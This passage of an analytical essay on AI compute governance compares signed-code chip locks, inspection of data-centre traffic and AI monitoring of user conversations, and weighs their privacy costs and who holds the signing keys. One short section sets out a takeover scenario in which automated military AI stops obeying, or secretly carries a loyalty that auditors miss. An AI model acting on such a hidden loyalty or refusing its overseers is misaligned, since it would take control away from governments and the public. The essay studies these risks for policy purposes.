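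Those hackers attacked through software, which is how most class breaks spread. A verified lock would therefore protect well against this kind of failure, which opens every chip at once. Verification is most practical for small programs. A program that compares a digest with a signed list might be simple enough to prove correct, but nobody can prove that an AI inspector will correctly judge whether a request is dangerous.

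Dalrymple considers it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against physical attack. But he is hopeful, because any device has a surface, and designers could in principle list every way through it and put a sensor or a source of noise in each one. However, an attacker needs to find only one way that the designers missed. Dalrymple divides the work into six smaller problems and acknowledges that engineers have not completely solved all of them.

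Inspecting sites avoids much of this engineering. Ansari rates inspection as ready to use now, though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. International inspectors have decades of experience checking nuclear and chemical facilities in states that agreed to the visits. As with seals, this experience provides little evidence about whether inspectors could find people who never declared a site.

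Short-lived licences could limit the damage from a firmware flaw. If every chip needed a new licence each week, the regulator could refuse to issue one until the owner installed the fix, and most chips would be safe within days. But an attacker could keep a chip on the old firmware and use the published exploit to run it without a licence. No one has tested such licences on AI chips against any attacker.

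O'Gara and colleagues are also somewhat reassured by how quickly the industry replaces its chips. If companies upgrade every two years and each generation fixes the last one's flaws, attackers have to keep finding new ones. This protects frontier training, which needs the newest chips in large numbers. But a small group can use discarded older chips, whose flaws people have had more time to find.

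### Checking the work from outside the chip

Instead of building a chip that both an owner and an inspector can trust, inspectors could check the chip's work from outside. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, proposes a way for rival states to do this. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore lets each side use its own computers and compare the results:

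1. Network taps, which are simple devices attached to the data cables, observe everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. They compute digests of this traffic and send only the digests to the inspectors.
2. The data centre's operator keeps the full records. Because the inspectors already have the digests, the operator can't change a record later without being caught.
3. The inspectors choose some digests at random. The operator must put the matching records into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
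4. Separate computers, trusted by the operator, the inspectors and a third party, repeat the recorded computation. They check that it gives the same answer, that the model was on the permitted list, and that nobody was using it for a forbidden purpose.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Both sides have to trust only the parts they can physically inspect. For instance, a splitter made of joined glass fibres can give each side a copy of the same signal, and a microscope is enough to check it. The inspectors never receive users' conversations or the model's weights.

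Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round numbers differently depending on how they divide up the work. The operator would have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Without these records, an operator who reported the work honestly could still fail the check.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It would use mostly existing components and fit chips already in service, so states could install it within weeks or months of an agreement. This is a large advantage over locks that require a new generation of chips. But nobody has built the complete system, and it would still need guards, cameras and inspections to stop an operator from sending data around the taps.

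The system detects violations after they happen. Cankaya borrows a condition for when this is enough to deter cheating: the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, must exceed what the cheater expects to gain. A state that wants to preserve a treaty has much more to lose from being caught than someone who expects to die in the attack.

Random sampling is also much better at finding large violations than small ones. If a fraction p of the records breaks the rules, a random sample of n records will include at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column of the table is for a case where a group asks 300 dangerous questions, each in a separate conversation, on a day when the service handles 10 million conversations.

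| Records checked | 1% break the rules | 0.1% break the rules | 300 in 10 million break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 8.6% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

A few thousand checks would expose an operator that devoted even a thousandth of its work to a secret project. The inspectors would have to repeat 100,000 conversations to have the same chance of sampling one of the group's questions, and the software would then have to recognise the question as dangerous. An AI inspector that reads every conversation as it happens would be more useful here, since it could also stop the answer.

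Keeping the records could still help. If investigators learned of a plot months later, they could search old conversations with better software than existed at the time.

All of this requires the inspectors to know where the chips are. Eight B200s running at full power use just under 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, so their electricity use and heat wouldn't make them easy to find. If a group kept them in a garage, the inspectors would have no tap on its network cables.

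## Whether controlling code intrudes less than watching people

The police would have to search homes or track people's purchases to find that garage, and chip controls are meant to make that unnecessary. They can do this for chips in registered data centres. But for chips that a small group already owns, a government might end up adding the kind of surveillance that the controls were supposed to replace.

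The table compares Bostrom's panopticon, in which everyone wears a camera, with the two alternatives.

| | Universal surveillance | Signed-code chips | AI inspection of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Everyone | Makers, owners and programmers of AI chips | Everyone who uses an inspected AI service |
| Information collected | What people say and do, all day | The chip's identity and owner, perhaps its region and amount of use | Questions, answers and uploaded files |
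| Blocking or reporting | Reports, so that officers can step in | Blocks | Either or both |
| Cost of an error to an innocent person | A police visit or, in Bostrom's extreme case, prison | A program that won't run | A refusal, a closed account, a stranger reading the conversation or a police visit |
| Harms it could catch | Any attack with visible preparations | Use of unapproved programs and models | Requests that look harmful, on services with an inspector |
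| What it takes to expand the powers | A new rule about what is suspicious | A new list for AI chips, but new hardware for other computers | A new instruction to the inspector |

Signed-code chips need the least information about people. A chip can compare a program's digest with a list, and refuse to run it, without reporting anything to anyone. Regulators would probably still want to know who owns the chip and roughly where it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, says the checks would show only a chip's approximate region, not what it was computing. IFP compares hardware verification to a car's odometer, which lets a seller prove how far the car has travelled. A meter that counts a chip's operations doesn't reveal what its owner asked, just as an odometer doesn't record where the driver went.

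Mistakes by a signed-code chip are also less personal. A scientist whose program is missing from the list may lose a week, but nobody suspects her of anything. An inspector that misreads a conversation can cause police to visit someone's home. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the distress caused by unannounced police visits as one reason for not reporting users too readily.

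However, a chip that collects no information about people can't recognise a dangerous person using an approved model. An inspector might, and the panopticon might also catch someone who never used AI. The three powers rank in roughly the same order by how easily they could be expanded. The panopticon would already record everything, so a government looking for its critics would need only a new search. A company can change what its inspector looks for overnight. Extending a chip lock to laptops would take years because it would require new laptops, so opponents would have time to object.

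### The comparison with nuclear inspection

In the online discussion that produced the $1,000 rule, Adam Scholl and Habryka agreed that a ban on AI data centres or powerful chips could be about as light as nuclear inspection. Scholl doubted that anything so light could prevent superintelligence permanently. Habryka thought a signing rule for fast chips, combined with limits on research, could do so without going drastically further than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

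Tarleton objected that nuclear rules affect people such as reactor operators and uranium handlers, whereas a signing rule would limit what far more people can run. He was considering how many people the rule would cover, while Habryka was considering how much it would change each person's life. They disagree less than it seems, since Tarleton could see calling the rule no more invasive than nuclear inspection if unrestricted ordinary processors stayed on sale and only a few chipmakers had to comply. The availability of unrestricted alternatives also underlies his objection to the comparison with phones, since nobody is obliged to accept a phone's locks.

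AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because it is a general-purpose technology. This matters for intrusion because many more people have an innocent use for a fast chip than for enriched uranium.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on research. Habryka said the IAEA had heavily curtailed work on cheaper ways to make nuclear weapons, and that governments could do the same for AI algorithms. Another participant replied that scientists freely study and publish on lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment cheap. The participant's doctoral adviser had written a book in the 1980s with a chapter on the subject, including directions for future research. Habryka accepted this description and proposed an equivalent for AI, in which the authorities would leave people doing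 related work in computer science alone but visit someone who tried to release a paper on doubling the efficiency of training.

That would be a considerable restriction on speech. Far more people want to improve AI in their spare time than want to improve nuclear weapons, so a government would have to restrain many more authors. Habryka expects a social stigma against AI development to provide much of the restraint, as it has for nuclear weapons, and Tarleton agreed that stigma would reduce the need for force. But stigma might do little to deter people who already want to cause mass harm.

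The participants also made different assumptions about cheap hardware:

- Habryka assumes that only industrial investment could bring dangerous training to ordinary computers, so governments could restrict the expensive chips and leave everything else alone. He points out that keeping people from buying $1 million worth of frontier hardware doesn't require a surveillance state.
- Tarleton thinks theorists might discover a much more efficient method without expensive experiments. Restricting investment would not prevent this, and the rule would then have to extend to cheaper machines.
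- Another participant doubted that training would have to fit on a laptop before the controls failed. A machine 100 or 1,000 times as powerful would still barely look like a data centre, and he expected such machines to be able to train models better than today's best within 10–15 years.

These assumptions all concern training. A small group that only wants to run an existing model can already do so on a few gaming cards, for much less than $1 million. A rule against misuse would therefore have to cover hardware in people's homes from the start, and Tarleton's count of the people affected is more relevant here than Habryka's comparison with phones.

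### Chips regulated like medicines

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published his July 2026 essay after several people called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. He distinguishes a rule's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it. A cocaine ban, for example, directly stops people from buying cocaine, but enforcing it has also led to unannounced police raids and drug cartels. He argues that chip rules would have mild effects of both kinds, and compares them with US rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug.

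The factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies must protect their stock and enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but Alexander doesn't think the rules have made the United States a police state. He expects chip factories to be even easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

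He estimates that Plan A's rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of US industries for how annoying the regulation is. A footnote gives three separate guesses:

| Source of the guess | Percentile now | Percentile under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 40th | 75th |
| A chip expert he consulted | 20th | 95th |
| The AI model Claude Fable | 60th | 97th |

The guesses about the present range from the 20th percentile to the 60th, so the 50th is only a rough middle. All of them predict that regulation would become much heavier, but a percentile ranks industries by how much regulation annoys them and doesn't measure their customers' privacy.

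The comparison is less reassuring on privacy than Alexander suggests. The prescription database records individual patients' medicines, so it is a narrow form of surveillance. Plan A's registers would list companies instead, which is better for privacy. But a rule that made cloud companies identify everyone who rents AI chips would create a record closer to the prescription database.

Besides the paperwork, Alexander concedes two drawbacks, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware and the ban on new open-weight models. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish research, which is meant to spread power among many companies. He argues that none of this amounts to surveillance, because nobody would search people's computers.

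Alexander also accuses critics of inconsistency. The US rules of January 2026 already require chipmakers to certify the physical security of their customers' customers and to have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. He doesn't remember hearing about these rules when they came in, and knows of no critic of Plan A who had commented on them. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the rules are harmless, because people may not have noticed them.

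The strongest objections from his readers concerned home computers. One reader had built a good home machine cheaply from old server parts and feared that registration would end this. He or she worried more about chips redesigned so that their owners couldn't use them for AI, and would accept controls only on hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary American 120-volt outlet. That limit would protect hobbyists but wouldn't stop a small group, because a standard 15-amp circuit supplies up to 1,800 watts and a B200 draws about 1,200. A house with several circuits could run several of the chips that the rules are mainly meant to control.

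Other readers doubted that engineers could make a useful chip that is bad at AI, because both AI and computer graphics consist largely of multiplying and adding grids of numbers. Defenders of the essay replied that AI chips specialise in very large grids, and that an inspector could use their specifications to tell them apart from other chips. One added that laws often draw arbitrary lines, for example by allowing an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four.

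A sceptic answered that nobody makes money by putting more hairs in apple butter, whereas chipmakers would design products to fall just below the limit. Those products would become the cheapest legal way to train AI, so regulators would lower the limit to cover them, and chipmakers would then design for the new limit. This is the most serious objection to Alexander's argument. He is right that the first rules would affect companies rather than ordinary people, but competition between chipmakers would lead regulators to keep lowering the limit towards ordinary people's computers.

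### Conversations that companies already check

AI inspection of use raises a different problem, because it involves reading what people ask. Alexander points out that companies already do this, citing the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In February 2026, the attacker killed eight people there and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

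O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the process in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The company banned the account but decided that it did not meet the threshold for referral to the police. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

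So the software found the right person, but the company misjudged how dangerous she was. The ban achieved little because she could open another account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, September 2026) covered an American journalist's finding that she had also got around ChatGPT's safeguards.

A referral might not have prevented the attack either. Police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. He may be right, since a warning might have led police to take the guns again. Signed-code chips would have made no difference to an attack with guns.

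Reporting seems to have worked better in Florida. In 2026 a former Goldman Sachs analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its staff reviewed them and the company told the FBI, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), which cites the Palm Beach Post. The FBI passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before the man's arrest. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. Detectives did not have to rely on the chats alone, because they could compare them with text messages he had sent his former girlfriend.

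The same article raises the concern that people will censor themselves. Someone with violent thoughts may need to talk about them but stay silent for fear of being reported to the police. The same fear would give a determined attacker a reason to switch to an open-weight model. Inspection could then work better on careless or ambivalent people than on groups that plan carefully.

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring considerably. By late February 2026 it had loosened its criteria, letting reviewers refer a user even if the user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. The company said it would report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account if it discovered the account today. The Logic reported that Eby wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and that he called the promised changes "cold comfort" to those affected by the shooting.

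In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT would also become more cautious when recent chats showed warning signs of violence. OpenAI was working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicted was under 18, even without those warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Each step may be sensible, but together they show how quickly a company can widen its monitoring without new hardware or a new law.

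OpenAI also said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. O'Leary puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions. With 200 million users, that would be about one referral per million users over the quarter. Very few people are therefore referred to the police, although software checks far more conversations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without knowing how many referrals were mistaken, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

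AI companies will probably face more pressure to report users than to hold back. After an attack, the public can see which warning a company did not report, but a person whom the police visited needlessly may never speak about it. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned after the shooting against making AI companies a "private surveillance wing of law enforcement". She expects the loss of privacy to affect marginalised groups most.

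Stored conversations can also serve purposes unrelated to mass harm. A Washington Post review found chatbot records in 12 public court cases over two years, according to Sega's *Разговорите с ChatGPT може да стигнат до съда*. In one, a teenager was suing technology companies over his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained chats in which he had discussed a possible settlement with his father. These conversations lack the legal protection that covers talks with a lawyer or doctor.

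### When the inspector reveals only a verdict

A company could reduce these risks by having its inspector report only a verdict. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a version of this for business customers, called Private Safety Processing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI заборонить зловживати розмовами з ChatGT*, the customer keeps the data on its own computers, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form, and holds the only keys. If the software detects a risk, it sends OpenAI a signal naming the type of violation. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation even then, but the customer can investigate its own records and choose to share extracts in an appeal.

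OpenAI already promised some customers that it would not keep their questions and answers, but its software still checked each message separately. The new system can look for patterns across many messages, such as someone approaching a forbidden subject in small steps. It lets software examine more of what people write while keeping the text from OpenAI's staff. When RBC-Ukraine reported on the system, a few partners, including Microsoft, were testing it, and OpenAI planned a full launch in September.

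There is a good argument that such a system is not surveillance. If software reads a message, finds nothing and keeps no record of it, no person has learned anything. Most people don't feel watched by a spam filter, although it reads all their email.

The comparison with a spam filter fails when the verdict goes to someone who can punish the user. A spam filter's verdict only moves a message to another folder. A verdict of "planning violence" with an account name attached contains very little information, but it is enough to send the police to someone's home. A verdict of "criticises the president" would be just as short. The amount of information in a verdict is therefore a poor measure of how intrusive the inspection is.

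An operator could also learn a lot by changing the question the inspector answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations (2²⁰), so twenty well-chosen questions could in principle single out one person among a million. Users would need to know which questions the inspector was answering and when they changed. Attestation could provide evidence of both, if the enclave had not been compromised.

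An inspector that only blocks harmful answers and tells nobody is closer to a lock than to surveillance. If it also sends its verdict outside the machine with a user's name attached, it is surveillance, though far narrower than making everyone wear a camera. If the inspector had only blocked answers, the FBI would not have learned of the Florida man's threats. A verdict without the text would not have helped the sheriff much, since detectives needed to read the threats.

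Letting the customer investigate works well when the customer is a hospital and the suspect is one of its employees. But if the customer is the small group itself, its members will not report themselves. OpenAI could close the group's account after enough warnings, but it could not show the police what the members had written.

### When chip control would reach everyone's computer

Chip controls intrude on few people as long as few people own the chips they cover. That depends partly on how regulators decide which chips to cover. If the price of chip performance kept falling by about 30% a year, a chip as powerful as a $40,000 H100 would cost $1,000 after a little over ten years. A rule for chips above $1,000 would then no longer cover it. A rule based on performance still would, but by then many gamers might own such a chip.

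Better compression could make the problem arrive much sooner. The 397-billion-parameter model takes up 199 gigabytes when compressed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model of that ability is dangerous and that researchers keep fitting the same ability into less memory. The table shows how long it would take before such a model fits on common devices.

| Yearly reduction in memory needed | Gaming card with 32 GB | Laptop with 16 GB | Phone with 8 GB |
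|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 years | 6.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 2 times | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 2.9 years |

These times are too short if compression reaches a limit, which is plausible because a smaller model has less room for facts, and too long if devices gain memory. They also apply only to devices working alone, although a group can combine seven gaming cards today.

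Plan A's warning sign, a doubling of consumer hardware, would come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. But that sign concerns training, and the danger from running models on ordinary computers could arrive years earlier. Some supporters of controls have already considered consumer devices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a list of proposed measures that included tracking consumer sales of computing power and building chips that can run AI models but not train them. Those chips would not stop a small group that already had a model from running it.

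If an ordinary laptop could run a model that helped someone cause mass harm, and defences could not limit that harm, chip control would become control of everyone's computer. Exempting laptops would leave open the easiest route to that harm. A lock on all computers would restrict what everyone could run, but it would still collect far less information than the panopticon, and Habryka hopes engineers could design it to protect privacy.

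But a lock in new laptops would not affect old ones. The world has about 7 billion phones and computers, and if people kept 1% of them after locked models replaced the rest, 70 million unlocked devices would remain. Governments could wait for these to wear out, which might take a decade or more, or search people's homes for them.

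## Who would hold the keys, and who would accept the lock

Under code signing, whoever holds the signing keys decides what the locked chips may run, whether the chips are in data centres or in people's homes. The holders might be a dozen officials or executives. They would be a small group too, and a lock that stops everyone else would add to their power.

Signed-code hardware would not stop misuse by the key holders, because a chip can check a signature but not the signer's motives. If they signed a program for tracking a president's opponents, the chip would run it just as it would run one for designing medicines. This kind of misuse would also tempt more people, since far more have wanted to rule a country than to kill millions of strangers.

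### Seizing power with approved AI

Until now, anyone trying to seize a country has needed help from thousands of people who could refuse. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could do the work of people who might refuse orders. In his conversation with Patel, Shulman described an AI takeover in which a government gives an order to its largely automated armed forces and finds that they no longer obey. He thought governments might build such forces despite the danger, because each would fear being helpless against a rival that had automated first. Automated forces that obeyed one person would be just as hard for everyone else to resist. Aarne and Petrie (2025) observe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that if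 a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI in effect controls the country.

A leader could openly order that military AI obey only him, but legislators and judges would then have a chance to object. If a few employees or a foreign intelligence service planted a secret loyalty in the AI, nobody else would know to object, and auditors have trouble finding such loyalties.

People could have exclusive access to a powerful model without tampering with it. About a million copies of a 397-billion-parameter model, each writing 50 tokens a second, could run on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, using the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token. A dozen people in charge of those chips could put all the copies to work on hacking, propaganda or military planning. A strict signing rule could make such an advantage easier to keep, because the signers could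 approve the strongest models for their own agencies and only weaker ones for everyone else.

The same hardware could also make a coup harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that guarantees about military AI might help keep it under democratic, civilian control. For example, the chips in military drones could accept a new model only if both the defence ministry and a parliamentary committee had signed it. So a lock could protect a country from its leaders or give those leaders more power, depending largely on how many people must sign and how independent they are of one another.

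### Sharing the keys

Cryptography can divide the power to sign, so that a chip accepts a program only if enough holders have approved it. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance, over the life of the system, of approving something abusive because of bribery, threats or ambition. If any two of three holders can sign, the chance of abuse is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If there are only two holders and both must sign, the chance that both wrongly sign is 0.05², or 0.25%, but either can halt everything by refusing. If each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. If any two of three holders can approve, a halt requires two refusals, so the chance of a wrongful one is again only 0.7%.

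These figures assume that the holders go wrong independently, which may not be true. One government can give orders to every holder in its territory. The holders may also keep their keys in the same model of device, with the same flaw, or rely on the same AI inspector to tell them what a program does. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance that a common cause corrupts all of them at once.

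| Signatures needed | Abuse, if holders are independent | Wrongful halt | Abuse, with a common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 7 of 7 | Less than one in a billion | 30% | 1.0% |

If one cause can corrupt all the key holders, adding more holders cannot bring the risk of abuse below 1%. Three genuine rivals, any two of whom can sign, would be safer (0.7%) than seven colleagues who must all sign (1.0%). But rivals are more likely to refuse. If each of the three had a 20% chance of refusing wrongly, the chance of a halt would rise to about 10%.

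The harm from a halt depends on whether chips keep working when nobody signs. If they need a new licence every week, a dispute among the key holders could shut down hospitals' computers along with everyone else's. The same dispute would only delay new programs if chips can keep running whatever is already on their list.

### Keys in the hands of rival states

Rival governments could hold the signing keys for FlexHEG, the proposed guard unit beside the AI chip. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a few major states or blocs act as approvers. Manufacturers put the approvers' public keys into each unit during assembly, and the unit accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

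Unanimity would stop one government from using the chips for its own political ends. But the rules could never be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver wanted, and negotiations might fall behind the technology. A vote of five out of seven would be quicker, but five states could turn the rules against the other two, for instance by slowing a type of chip that mainly one of those two used. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason.

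Because each set of rules would expire, a single approver could stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign the next set. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules. With three approvers, each with a 5% chance of refusing, new rules would fail to pass about 14% of the time, but an extension needing only two signatures would fail 0.7% of the time.

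If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures would help. The approvers could also keep their keys in guard units that number everything they sign and refuse to sign two conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

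A more serious danger is that one state might find a way around the lock on its own chips and then veto the update that would fix the flaw. It could then ignore rules that its rivals still had to obey. Aarne and Petrie accept that even this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

The approvers would also have to trust the hardware. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG, so a rival is unlikely to accept an American design on trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending all data through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the unit if their outputs differ. Alternatively, each bloc could build the tamper-resistant cases for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to build them well. In Aarne and Petrie's example, duplicating parts might raise the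 cost of protection from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, or from $2,000 to $4,000 on a $40,000 chip.

### Limits on future rules

Chip owners might accept the lock more readily if their chips could not load certain rules, whoever signed them. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each ruleset restrict later ones. But a chip can check only precise conditions, and nobody knows how to express "don't disadvantage particular states" as one.

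A ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter, would be simpler. Manufacturers could create one just by leaving updates optional, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But owners could then decline to fix security flaws, and governments could not add a restriction when they learned of a new danger. A ratchet therefore suits a system that starts very strict, perhaps after a disaster, and relaxes as researchers learn what is safe.

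Aarne and Petrie compare FlexHEG's permanent basic rules to a bill of rights, because they would guarantee some computing to everyone. The approvers could also approve certain models irrevocably. This would protect a business that had built its products on an approved model, but it would also protect a small group's use of that model if testers later found it was dangerous.

Licences involve a similar trade-off. If a signature from any one of several states were enough, an owner's chips would stop only if all of them refused. With three states and a 5% chance that each wrongly refuses, an honest owner would lose access only about once in 8,000 cases. But a dangerous owner would need to fool just one state. If each state had a 10% chance of approving such an owner by mistake, the chance that at least one did so would be 27%.

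### Whether states would keep an agreement

States could also use FlexHEG without rulesets, under an agreement based on verification. The units would produce evidence of what each side had been doing but would not block anything, and a state that broke the agreement would face retaliation. This would give governments little new power over chip owners, because the owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand.

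Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether states would keep their word. There are two rival blocs, and each values the present balance of power at 1, winning the AI race at U, and either losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let p be the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if

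U(1 − p)w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc should break the agreement only if moving first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a confident leader might be tempted to move first. Nobody can measure how much a government values winning, and its leaders may put the risk of catastrophe far below 10%.

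Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than enforced rules. With verification, the other side could respond as soon as the cheating was discovered, which would keep w close to one half. With enforced rules, it would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips, while the cheater's lead grew.

Verification does much less about small groups, because they wouldn't report. Rules built into a chip would still apply if it were stolen, at least until somebody broke the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest, for instance, that a simple detector in the guard unit might block some kinds of risky biological data, although they don't expect chips to recognise malicious use in general. The agreement that states would accept most easily is therefore likely to do the least against small groups.

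### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried once before to put a chip into private equipment with the government holding the keys. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen to them. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key in two halves, one at NIST, its standards institute, and the other at a Treasury office. Investigators with legal authority could get both halves and decrypt the calls.

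This was a two-of-two rule, but both holders belonged to the same executive branch, so the president could pressure both. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed the plan, and foreign customers had little reason to buy phones whose keys were in Washington. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the government's access. By 1996 the government had abandoned the chip.

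Clipper is an imperfect comparison for AI chips because it let the government decrypt private calls, while a signing key would let its holder block programs. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, and people who wanted privacy could use encryption software that gave nobody else a key. A lock on AI chips would face less competition, because buyers couldn't download an unlocked chip as they could encryption software. But foreign buyers would have the same worry about who held the key.

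### Nvidia between two governments

Both the Chinese and US governments have pressured Nvidia over hidden controls. In 2025, after the United States lifted export restrictions on the H20, a chip designed for China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The regulator also demanded documents, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported.

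Some US lawmakers wanted more control over exported chips. In May 2025, they introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required tracking technology and left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

That August, David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, replied to both in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He listed some of the equipment that contains Nvidia's chips, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

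His post is mainly about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. An offline licence would not be secret if Nvidia explained it to every buyer, but buyers could still fear that the key holder might refuse them a licence during a trade dispute. A Chinese company would have good reason to avoid a chip that needed regular permission from Washington, and China is developing its own chips. A lock under American control could therefore lose customers in a country that would need to take part in any worldwide rule.

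### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve a revised Chip Security Act, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Reports differ on what the revised bill requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown.

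The difference comes from how the bill defines a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and that on-site audits would count. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to require it. The requirement would use techniques that were already feasible when the law took effect, so chipmakers would not have to develop a new mechanism.

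Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason. The objection doesn't require legal expertise, which Rehman doesn't claim to have.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

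In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips such as the B200 to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet held the final votes.

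The Chip Security Act targets smuggling to rival countries and covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would do nothing about a small group that bought and used its chips inside the country.

### Chip tracking now in use

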